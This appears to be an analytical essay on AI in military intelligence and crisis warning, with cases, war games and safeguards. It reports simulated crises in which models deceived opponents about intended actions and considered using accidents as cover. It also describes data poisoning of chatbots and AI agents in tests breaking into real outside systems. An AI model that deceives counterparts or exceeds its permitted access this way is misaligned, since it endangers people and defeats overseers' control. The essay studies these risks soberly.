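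Intelligence agencies want language models to interpret evidence because analysts spend so much time reading and writing. According to Fortune (2024), Rhombus Power, the firm that says it foresaw the invasion of Ukraine, used generative AI to summarise evidence for American agencies as early as 2019. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) cites media reports that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot Claude during operations targeting leaders in Venezuela and Iran.

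A score of 4 only shows an analyst where to look, so few people would mistake it for a finding about someone's plans. A paragraph explaining the score already contains inferences from trace to activity, anomaly and intention, and a reader can't easily tell which of them the evidence supports. Because a language model writes by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, an invented explanation can read as well as a sound one. Clark (2025) warned of this risk in *The Dangers of Overreliance*, drawing on experience of intelligence work in American special operations units. Within a year, an analyst at a special operations command provided an example of it.

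### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a US intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026).

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises how the mistake happened. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's role and called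 the operation off.

CNN relied on anonymous sources, and they did not all describe the same things. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passages that show who said what:

| Claim | CNN's sources |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four people |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two and one other person |
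| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One person |

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately comment either. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot check the verdict "entirely false". The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst found the error, but in the passages from CNN, the analyst wrote the report and other officials found the error.

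The mistake was about the ship's cargo rather than its behaviour. It did not involve a baseline, an unusual route or an alert, so it is not evidence about how well anomaly detection works. It belongs with the sensor errors, because the report described a shipment that apparently did not exist. The chatbot's output was like a report that an informant had made up. Analysts can usually check an unreliable informant's record, but the chatbot's output reached commanders under the analyst's name and in a familiar format.

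The format matters because readers use it to judge how far to trust a claim. Suppose that one ship in 1,000 on this route carries weapons components, and that a careful analyst would report 80% of those ships and wrongly report one innocent ship in 1,000 (the numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is 800, and a report raises the probability that a ship carries components from 0.1% to about 44%. If a chatbot also reports 80% of those ships but wrongly reports one innocent ship in 50, the ratio falls to 40 and the probability to about 4%. Commanders who believe that a careful analyst wrote the report might reasonably send aircraft, but if they knew that a chatbot wrote it, they should first ask to see the manifest.

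Mixing public records with secret intercepts could have made matters worse, because readers who see them cited together tend to assume that each supports the conclusion. If only the chatbot connected them, readers are relying on its guess.

People made this kind of mistake long before chatbots. In 1993 American officials said that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US forces followed the ship for weeks, and inspectors who searched it in a Saudi port found none of the chemicals. China protested angrily but there was no fighting, so the claim that the 2026 report almost started a war may be too strong. But an armed boarding at sea in 2026 would have been much more dangerous, because the *Yinhe* was not sailing near an American war and the inspectors searched it in port with China's agreement.

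It is unclear whether AI has made false reports more common. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, but nobody has published a count of them or of similar errors by people working without AI. The case does show that a chatbot's guess can pass through an intelligence system and be mistaken for finished work. The analyst apparently did not notice the error, which fits research described by Defense One (2026) on how little people check language models' output.

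### Chinese firms and the build-up against Iran

Shortly before that war began in February 2026, Chinese companies were using AI to track the American build-up from public and commercial data. This time the signs of a build-up were real, and an attack followed.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* describes two such firms, both in Hangzhou. MizarVision combines satellite photographs with the signals that ships and aircraft broadcast. Images credited to it showed two American carrier groups heading to the region, and the numbers and types of aircraft gathering at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Jing'an Technology said that in a few days around the start of February it had located more than 100 US warships and dozens of aircraft, and recorded over 100,000 military movements.

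MizarVision's images are fairly good evidence that it could find and identify aircraft on the ground. The only source for Jing'an's totals is Jing'an itself. The company also published, then deleted, what it called a recording of two American stealth bombers talking to each other. US officials doubt that such firms can intercept those communications.

Neither company appears to have predicted the war. The Philadelphia Inquirer's account includes no advance statement from either that the United States would attack, or when. MizarVision claims on its website that it "quickly identified" where the weapons were, which describes detection rather than prediction. The carriers and aircraft would have looked much the same if Washington had only wanted to frighten Iran into a concession.

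An earlier case shows the gap between detection and prediction more clearly. MizarVision also claims to have tracked the American build-up around Venezuela "months in advance" of the operation that captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Analysts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the operation still surprised Beijing, which they took as a sign that the companies exaggerate what they can do. But even if MizarVision tracked every ship correctly, the Chinese government may have been unsure what the ships were for. China's leaders may also have had good intelligence and misjudged it, as Israel's did in 1973.

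The companies also have no reason to advertise any American build-ups they tracked that ended without an attack. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suspects that Chinese intelligence is under pressure after the surprise in Venezuela and that it finds it helpful when companies say they can see everything.

Language models have made this kind of tracking available to people without a satellite company. Schuler reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked user who had used Claude to help write software for finding and following US naval forces from public information. The resulting material included the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, and a list of websites that reveal naval movements. Such tracking belongs to the first inference, from trace to activity, where software has improved most. A user can learn from it where a ship is, but much less about its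 captain's orders.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Real crises are too rare and too secret to show how well a language model reads an opponent, so some researchers have made models play against each other in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played games between the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

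On every turn, each model first assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions. Payne scored these from -95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with the first use of a nuclear weapon against a military target at 450, but the models saw only descriptions in words. Each model could see what its opponent had announced and done over the last five turns, along with any major betrayals from earlier.

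| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Its actions matched its announcements | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Opponents rated its recent announcements highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Its forecasts were within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Its forecasts were at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |

The models could tell an erratic opponent from a consistent one, since they trusted Gemini much less than the other two. But they trusted Claude about as much as GPT-5.2, and Claude's average honesty misled them. Of Claude's actions scoring below 200, 84% matched what it had announced, but of those scoring between 200 and 500, 70% were more aggressive than announced. Its opponents could see this in their records and still did not adjust. An observer who judges a rival's honesty by one overall figure will make the same mistake if the rival is truthful about small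 things and deceptive about large ones.

GPT-5.2 detected that Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, but attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne interprets this as GPT-5.2 projecting its own restraint onto an opponent that was escalating on purpose. American officials made a similar error about Japan in 1941.

The scoring makes it hard to tell whether the forecasting figures are as good as they look. Comprehensive sanctions score 30 and a full-scale ground assault scores 80, so a model that forecast sanctions when the adversary invaded would be off by only 50 points, while confusing one level of nuclear attack with the next could produce an error of 150. An average over all turns is therefore a poor measure of whether a model would foresee an invasion.

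The worst forecasts came in games with a deadline, meaning a fixed final turn. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games that it lost all four it played against the other models, but it won six of eight with a deadline. In one of these, it had spent 18 turns acting cautiously and often doing less than it threatened. Gemini noted this pattern and forecast an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, which the simulation's accident rule then escalated to all-out nuclear war. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat.

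This resembles the conditioning of Israeli analysts before October 1973, though GPT-5.2 may not have planned it. Its stated reason for attacking was that it was losing and time was running out. Gemini also had information about the deadline, but it gave more weight to 18 turns of past behaviour than to a change in what its opponent stood to lose.

The accident rule created unintended escalations, which are hard to study in real crises. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, including threats, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with an action up to three steps higher. The side that had the accident knew about it, but the opponent saw only the more aggressive action. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

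An opponent that treated every surprise as deliberate would have been right most of the time about Claude, which often exceeded its announcements on purpose. GPT-5.2 exceeded its announcements by 50 points or more on only about 10% of turns, so an accident was a much more serious possibility. The record did not help an opponent tell accidents from deliberate moves. It marked large jumps into nuclear action as major escalations and kept them in view long after other moves had dropped out, so an opponent could presumably remember an accident as a betrayal.

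The side that had the accident could explain it publicly, but could also exploit it. GPT-5.2 wrote that an accident had created a "madman" window, because Claude might now think GPT-5.2 was unpredictable. Claude considered using an accident as cover for a deliberate nuclear move, since the opponent would see both as parts of one plan. An opponent therefore had good reason to doubt even a true claim of an accident.

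These results come from 21 games with models that have since been replaced by newer ones. The rules also encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory. The models received an accurate record of everything the opponent had done, which no intelligence service has. They only had to infer the opponent's intentions from that record, but they still made serious mistakes when a quiet opponent changed its behaviour.

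*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a larger study, gave eight models 151 scenarios in many variations and asked what a government should do. It doesn't fill the gap, because the questions had no correct answers and the models did not have to judge what an opponent intended. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, shuffling the order of the options, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. If readings of a rival's intentions vary as much, an analyst who asks once may get an answer that the next attempt would contradict. Asking five times would reveal the instability, but five matching answers from one model would not be five independent opinions.

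### The case for machine forecasters

In a 2025 report for Britain's Alan Turing Institute and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Balakrishnan and colleagues were more hopeful about tracking indicators than about predicting wars. Language models seem well suited to tracking. The National Indications Center worked to a weekly schedule, but a language model can read foreign newspapers, shipping notices and intercepted messages every hour, match each item to an indicator and record the date and source.

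A language model could also measure how often each sign appears when no attack is coming, which the old lists left out. Counting reports of blood drives or cancelled leave in twenty years of local newspapers would once have taken a team months. If a model can do it in an afternoon, analysts can replace a guessed likelihood ratio with a measured one, at least for signs that leave a public record. This may be the most useful thing language models can do for warning, and it doesn't require them to infer anyone's intentions.

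The evidence that language models can also forecast has become much stronger. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which people and programs give probabilities for future events. AFP (2026), in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, a contest no AI had won before. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best programs on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, whereas they had led by 20 points in the spring of 2025.

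Metaculus scores forecasts logarithmically, so a lead of 20 points means the professionals gave what happened a probability roughly 22% higher than the programs did. A lead of 0.26 points means a difference of about 0.3%.

These contests are a better test than a replayed crisis or a single reported success, because nobody knows the answers when the programs make their forecasts, and the organisers count every question, including those where nothing happened. Programs can answer thousands of questions a day, so they would be valuable even if they only matched the best human forecasters.

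Yet a surprise attack differs from most contest questions, and a program's score would hardly show how well it can warn of one. Suppose a contest has 300 questions, one of which asks whether a certain country will be attacked this season. Program A always answers 2.5%, the historical rate. Program B gives the same answer in quiet seasons but raises it to 50% when it detects real preparations before an attack. In a season without an attack, the two programs tie. In the season of the attack, B earns about 300 points more on that question, an average of 1 point per question across the contest. If attacks come once in forty seasons, it could take decades to discover that B gives better warning. A program could also reach the top of the table while being no better than A at warning of attacks.

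Someone also has to think of the right question. In 1941 it was about Pearl Harbor, and hardly anyone in Washington was asking it. In a contest, the organisers choose the questions. Language models could help by generating thousands of unlikely questions, but each would add a small chance of a false alarm.

Most contest questions also concern events such as elections, inflation and court rulings, which are uncertain but which nobody is trying to hide from the forecasters. Some questions are about wars, where governments bluff and lie in public, so forecasting these well must require some resistance to deception. The organisers could measure that resistance by publishing separate scores for events that one side was actively concealing, though there might be only a handful each year.

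The ten programs may also be less independent than ten people, since many developers build on the same few language models and search the same news. This does little harm in ordinary seasons, but a deception that fooled one program would probably fool several, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

### Deceiving the machines

Governments already know that software is used to monitor them. When asked in spring 2026 about rivals passing intelligence to Iran, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth told reporters that "ultimately we move things around", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

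American planners had done this on a large scale a year earlier. On 21 June 2025 amateur trackers noticed B-2 stealth bombers flying west from Missouri over the Pacific, and news organisations reported that the planes seemed to be heading for Guam. Seven other B-2s were flying east with little radio traffic, and that night they bombed Iranian nuclear sites. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the next morning that the westward flight had been a decoy.

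Software that monitored public flight data would easily have detected the decoy bombers and correctly reported that they were crossing the Pacific. The mistake would have been to assume that no other bombers were flying. A program can only count the flights that appear in its data, and here the Americans had decided which flights would appear.

It is hard to say how much the decoy contributed to the surprise, because B-2s are difficult to detect on radar and the White House had said two days earlier that President Trump would decide within two weeks whether to attack. There is no public evidence that Iran was relying on software to follow the bombers.

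Faking a ship's position costs less than flying a bomber. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and receivers normally accept whatever the message contains. In June 2021, tracks showed a British and a Dutch warship leaving Odesa in Ukraine and sailing to within about two nautical miles of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol, but live webcams showed both ships still in port. Five days later the British ship, HMS *Defender*, did sail close to Crimea, and Russia said it had fired warning shots. A system that had stored the false track would have treated the real voyage as the second approach in a week.

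Some tricks that would not deceive a person can deceive an image-recognition program. Satellite photographs from 2023 showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then US Central Command's chief technology officer, explained in 2024 that the tyres can stop such a program from identifying an aircraft.

Language models have given adversaries another way to deceive AI systems, because they take in text from almost anywhere. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in about a third of its tests. The network publishes millions of articles that few people read, and some researchers think it is aimed mainly at AI systems. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate, about 5%, and concluded that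 chatbots repeated such claims mostly when little else had been written on a subject.

The lower figure is reassuring for questions about well-known events, but intelligence analysts often ask about obscure ones. There may be only a few web pages about a particular cargo ship. Anyone who wanted a chatbot to link that ship to a weapons programme would need to add only a few more, such as a false company record and a post on a shipping forum. Nothing suggests that this happened in the case CNN reported, but that chatbot did combine public information with classified intercepts, so planted text could have reached a secret report the same way.

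Defenders of AI reply that software can compare far more sources than a person can, and that a deception must now be consistent across all of them. The argument is strong when the sources are independent. The webcams at Odesa exposed the false tracks, and a program could make such comparisons for every warship in the world. But this only helps if the program reports the contradictions it finds. A language model asked for a clear account of where the ships went might reconcile the sources without telling the reader that they disagreed.

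### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Even the misleading behaviour described so far came from people's decisions. In 2026, AI systems began to produce activity that looked hostile but that no person had ordered.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

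To the targeted organisation, these were real intrusions. Its logs would be accurate, so this was not sensor error, and its software would be right to flag the activity as an anomaly. The difficulty comes in the last step, inferring intent, because an investigator who traces the intrusion to an American company will naturally ask what the company or its government wanted, when the people running the test wanted a test score.

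None of these incidents is known to have caused a dispute between rival states. But they could weaken a useful warning sign, since a state preparing to attack may first break into its neighbour's power grid or ports. If stray AI agents make such intrusions common in peacetime, each one becomes weaker evidence of a coming attack, as Egypt's call-ups did in 1973. A government that had not heard about the stray agents would still take an intrusion as strong evidence of a coming attack.

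An explanation from the other side may arrive too late to help. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health data portal in June and that the government did not hear of it until September. Australia and the United States are allies, and the prime minister called the direct effects minor, but a three-month delay would be far too long between rivals in a crisis.

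A foreign government might not believe even a quick explanation. A government that had ordered an intrusion could also blame a runaway AI system, so the statement alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The models in Payne's games faced the same problem whenever an opponent might be lying about an accident. The test's full logs would be much better evidence, but sharing them would show the foreign government how the company's model had broken in.

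## From warning to action: experiments, alerts and safeguards up to 2026

A mistaken reading usually does little harm until someone acts on it. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a half-hour trip to Dubai, for an Iranian fighter. They shot it down about seven minutes after first detecting it, killing all 290 people aboard.

### An airliner over the Gulf, July 1988

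Iran and Iraq were at war, and the US Navy was protecting tankers in the Gulf. In *The Fog of War*, the Navy historian Cox (2018) recounts that the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats that morning and had followed them into Iranian waters. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The *Vincennes*'s crew knew that Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there and might attack over the 4 July weekend.

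The misidentification began when an operator on the *Vincennes* picked up a radio code used by Iranian F-14s and attributed it to the aircraft that had just taken off. The code probably came from a military plane on the ground. It never appeared again, but the crew now called the aircraft an F-14. A sailor looked for the flight in the timetable and did not find it, partly because the plane was 27 minutes late.

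The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar and computers, recorded the aircraft climbing steadily. A petty officer kept reporting that it was descending towards the ship, even though his own screen showed it climbing. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) suggests "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure what is happening fail to take in evidence that does not fit. The captain's adviser on air threats passed on the report without looking at his own console, which showed the same data. Three other crew members supported the report, though perhaps not independently.

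Cox gives another explanation. The captain, Will Rogers, asked about the aircraft by a track number that the computer had since reassigned to an American jet, which was descending. The official investigation never reconciled the crew's reports with the recorded data, so both explanations remain possible. Under either one, the aircraft Rogers asked about was not descending, and the false report came from a person.

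The two commanders who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much this error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered warnings. But an airliner bound for Dubai would also have left that airfield and flown toward the ship, and the Americans had broadcast their warnings on distress frequencies rather than the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using. Crowe's reasons explain why Rogers was afraid, but they are weak evidence that the aircraft was attacking.

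David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. He had his ship point its missile radar at the aircraft, and it did not react, though a fighter probably would have. He also noticed that it was climbing and sending out none of an F-14's radar signals. But he assumed that the *Vincennes*'s more advanced radar gave Rogers a better picture, so he did not tell its crew.

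*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the case as one in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Crowe's review contradicts this, saying that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Aegis measured the climb correctly, but people had to interpret it.

### Three objects over North America, February 2023

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The air defence command NORAD had missed earlier balloons because its radars filtered out small, slow objects, which would otherwise have cluttered the screens. Operators relaxed the filters and began to see more objects. Between 10 and 12 February American fighters shot down three of them, off Alaska, over Canada's Yukon and over Lake Huron. On 16 February President Biden said the three were most likely balloons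 belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers.

A rise in detections after a change to the sensors is not evidence of more activity. The filters had also left NORAD without a baseline for small, slow objects, so each one looked like an anomaly. People also still had a real Chinese balloon in mind.

The objects were flying high enough to endanger airliners, which gave officials another reason to shoot, regardless of anyone's intentions. They believed nobody was aboard, so a mistake would waste a missile and destroy someone's balloon. They were therefore justified in shooting on much weaker evidence than Rogers needed.

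### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

The crew of the *Vincennes* overlooked correct data from a machine, but people can also trust a machine that is wrong. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air defence missiles killed three people, partly because an automated aid made an error and the crews usually left it on its automatic settings. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) use "automation bias" to mean relying too much on such aids, and "algorithm aversion" to mean the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's good advice.

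They tested both on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change the answer. (In some rounds there was no adviser.)

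People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after about 20% of the AI's suggestions. The figure was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. That is plausible, but the percentages combine good advice with bad, so they show how often people relied on the AI, not how often they were wrong to do so. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so they had some reason to take advice from any source.

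In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the survey group in 9.0%. Both groups appeared to reject correct advice about 45% of the time.

The 45% figure is probably too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and about 44% of these rounds included an AI adviser. That gives roughly 520 trials with advice, and the published results cover 516. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it would have contradicted the cadet in only about half of these trials. The results therefore seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and to count cadets who were right from the start as having rejected correct advice.

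The difference in following wrong advice is more convincing. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for skill and other differences. Military training may explain this, but the cadets also received course credit and took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

In all these trials, the participant could check the AI against a guide to the aircraft's features, but no such guide exists for a rival's intentions. A more accurate AI would not necessarily make people more careful, either. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people followed wrong advice more often when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

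War games put people under more realistic pressure. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the journalist Keating (2026) describes playing in one at Stanford's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025. Congressional-style staffers and China specialists played Chinese military leaders. They could switch on an AI system that coordinated their ships' defences and had been 95% accurate in tests. Every group required a human to approve each shot, however dangerous the crisis became.

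Despite the players' caution, the system then malfunctioned and killed Americans. The organisers had scripted this, so it isn't evidence of how often such systems fail. The players' caution is evidence of how people behave, though only in a game. It was also sensible, because a system that assessed 200 ships and aircraft a day and misjudged 5% of them would make ten mistakes daily.

Language models seem less cautious. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs the Hoover games, has also had chatbots play them, and Futurism quotes her as saying "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation". In Kenneth Payne's simulated crises, at least one model used nuclear weapons in 95% of games, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a US-China crisis and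 found broad agreement, but significant differences in the specific actions they chose.

It is unclear why models escalate. League and Dawson (2026) ask this in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, after running a game in which AI models played two nuclear states with a border dispute. Other researchers told Keating that the right instructions produce more restrained advice. An essay in War on the Rocks points out that war games are useful because the players bring human experience and professional beliefs, so games between models are weak evidence of what officers would do with a model's advice.

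### How a precaution becomes evidence

None of these experiments shows what happens when two governments monitor each other with software. The Chinese exercises around Taiwan in May 2024 provide a realistic setting for considering this. China announced them on the morning they began, three days after President Lai took office, and ended them the next day. Other governments watched more closely and paid more attention to their forces' readiness. Dennis Phua discusses the case in an RSIS commentary and stresses that it was not an AI crisis.

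Suppose, however, that both sides had relied on anomaly detection. The exchange might have gone like this:

1. Taiwan's software flags Chinese landing ships loading at more ports than in earlier exercises.
2. As a precaution, Taiwan disperses its fighters to other airfields and the United States sends extra surveillance flights.
3. China's software flags both moves as anomalies, and analysts in Beijing wonder whether the surveillance aircraft are choosing targets.
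4. China readies missile units and keeps its ships at sea after the exercise was due to end.
5. Taiwan's software flags the missile units and the ships, and analysts take them as confirmation of the first alert.

Each step is reasonable and every sensor reading is correct, but Taiwan gives too much weight to the last piece of evidence. Suppose (with invented numbers) that China would ready its missiles before 80% of invasions but during only 10% of ordinary exercises. The likelihood ratio is 8, which would raise a 5% chance of invasion to about 30%. But once Taiwan has dispersed its fighters, China might ready its missiles in 60% of harmless cases too. The ratio would then be only 1.3, which would raise the chance of invasion from 5% to about 7%.

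Software that has no record of its own side's recent operations will use the wrong ratio. The remedy is to provide that record, as with the Watch Committee in the 1950s.

Such exchanges often die out. If each response is half as large as the move that prompted it, the tenth will be tiny. If each is 20% larger, the tenth will be about six times the size of the first move. Faster software could fit ten responses into a day instead of a fortnight, even if it doesn't make them larger.

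In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) worry about this speed and about AI giving leaders more information than they can absorb in a crisis. Keating recalls the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9% within minutes. The comparison is useful but limited, because those programs could trade without human approval, while most military moves still need an order. There is no public case of two countries' warning systems driving each other into a crisis. During Able Archer 83, American officers ended a possible spiral by not responding to the Soviet alert.

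### What each safeguard can catch

A second independent source is a good way to catch sensor errors. The radar on the *Sides* showed the airliner climbing, and one radio message from Carlson might have saved it. A second source would not have helped around Taiwan, where nobody doubted that the Chinese ships were there.

Checking how a report was produced catches made-up claims and unsupported guesses. Such a check stopped the planned boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026, when officials discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. On the *Vincennes*, this check would have meant looking at a console. It would not have helped in step 5 of the Taiwan example, where every report was accurate and well sourced.

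Advance notice of an exercise can prevent people from misreading it, but only if the notice reaches the right people, which Norway's notice of its 1995 research rocket did not. Notice also can't expose an attack disguised as an exercise, like Egypt's in 1973. Under the Vienna Document, a European security agreement, members announce large exercises at least 42 days ahead and can ask one another to explain unusual troop movements. Ukraine asked Russia for an explanation in February 2022, and Russia did not give one. The refusal was some evidence that Russia intended to attack, though a government that was only bluffing might also have refused. China and the United States have a weaker, voluntary arrangement from 2014 that does not include Taiwan.

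A hotline lets a government ask what a military movement means before it responds. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that direct communication and having hours to decide helped keep Cold War proxy conflicts from becoming wars between the great powers. A hotline helps much less when leaders have only minutes to decide, and it doesn't help at all if the other side doesn't answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. The two militaries later resumed contact, and in November 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said they had agreed to set up channels for defusing incidents.

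Even when someone answers, an attacker can easily deny planning an attack, so the call is more useful if it leads to a step that an attacker would be reluctant to take, such as sending the landing ships back to port.

Human control of nuclear weapons prevents software from launching them by itself. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the power to decide on nuclear war. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* traces this agreement to five years of unofficial talks. The agreement is a political statement that does not include Russia or provide for inspections, and it would be very hard to verify what software another country runs in its command posts.

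It also leaves open how much AI can shape the information that leaders receive. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast asked how reassuring human control is if everything the human knows comes from AI. Rogers himself gave the order to fire, but he was acting on a false report. Still, a person can notice that a report makes no sense, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, so human control is worth having even though it is not enough. An expert quoted in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) said the Pentagon apparently had no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command.

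Wider agreements on military AI are voluntary or unfinished. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed an American-led political declaration that asks them to train personnel to understand the limits of AI systems and to reduce automation bias. Such training might help with errors like the Patriot accidents, but it does not address how a rival will interpret a precaution. In November 2026, governments meeting at the UN in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported. Experts have two years to write the rules, and governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding.

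### Four questions, and the danger of waiting

Some safeguards limit the harm from an error without catching it. Phua proposes that governments ask four questions before acting on a warning from an AI system:

- Can others see the response?
- Can the government reverse it if the assessment changes?
- Does it create commitments that are hard to undo?
- Does it narrow later options before anyone is confident about what the activity means?

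Applied to some possible responses to a warning, the questions might give these answers:

| Response | Visible | Reversible | Hard to undo commitments | Narrows options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point a satellite at a port | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cancel some officers' leave | Perhaps | Yes | No | No |
| Disperse fighters | Yes | Yes | No | Somewhat |
| Publicly promise to defend an ally | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
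| Fire at an approaching aircraft | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A government could take the first two steps on weak evidence and use the time to look for better evidence. This is good advice, but governments can now hide fewer steps, since even private companies track ships and aircraft. A rival that discovers hidden preparations may also find them more alarming than announced ones.

Phua accepts that in some crises delay would be too dangerous. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Gulf. The ship did not fire back, and 37 sailors died. In response, the Navy revised its rules to make clear that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. This lowered the threshold for firing and made a false alarm more likely. Rogers was operating under those rules the following year.

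The risk of delaying to make a check depends on how long the check takes. Rogers learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire, and checking the aircraft's altitude would have taken seconds. Tracing the stray military code to a plane on the ground might have taken longer than he had. An instruction to "verify before acting" is therefore little help to an officer unless it specifies which checks to make and when to stop.

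In a slower crisis, a visible precaution may prevent the attack. If China were preparing to invade, seeing Taiwan's fighters disperse might persuade it to wait, which a hidden measure could not do. Suppose that dispersing them openly would deter one in five real invasions but turn 1% of false alarms into equally bad wars. Taiwan should then disperse them whenever the chance of invasion exceeds about 5%. If 5% of false alarms would become wars, the threshold rises to 20%. Nobody has reliable estimates of either rate, so two careful governments could receive the same warning and reasonably choose opposite responses.
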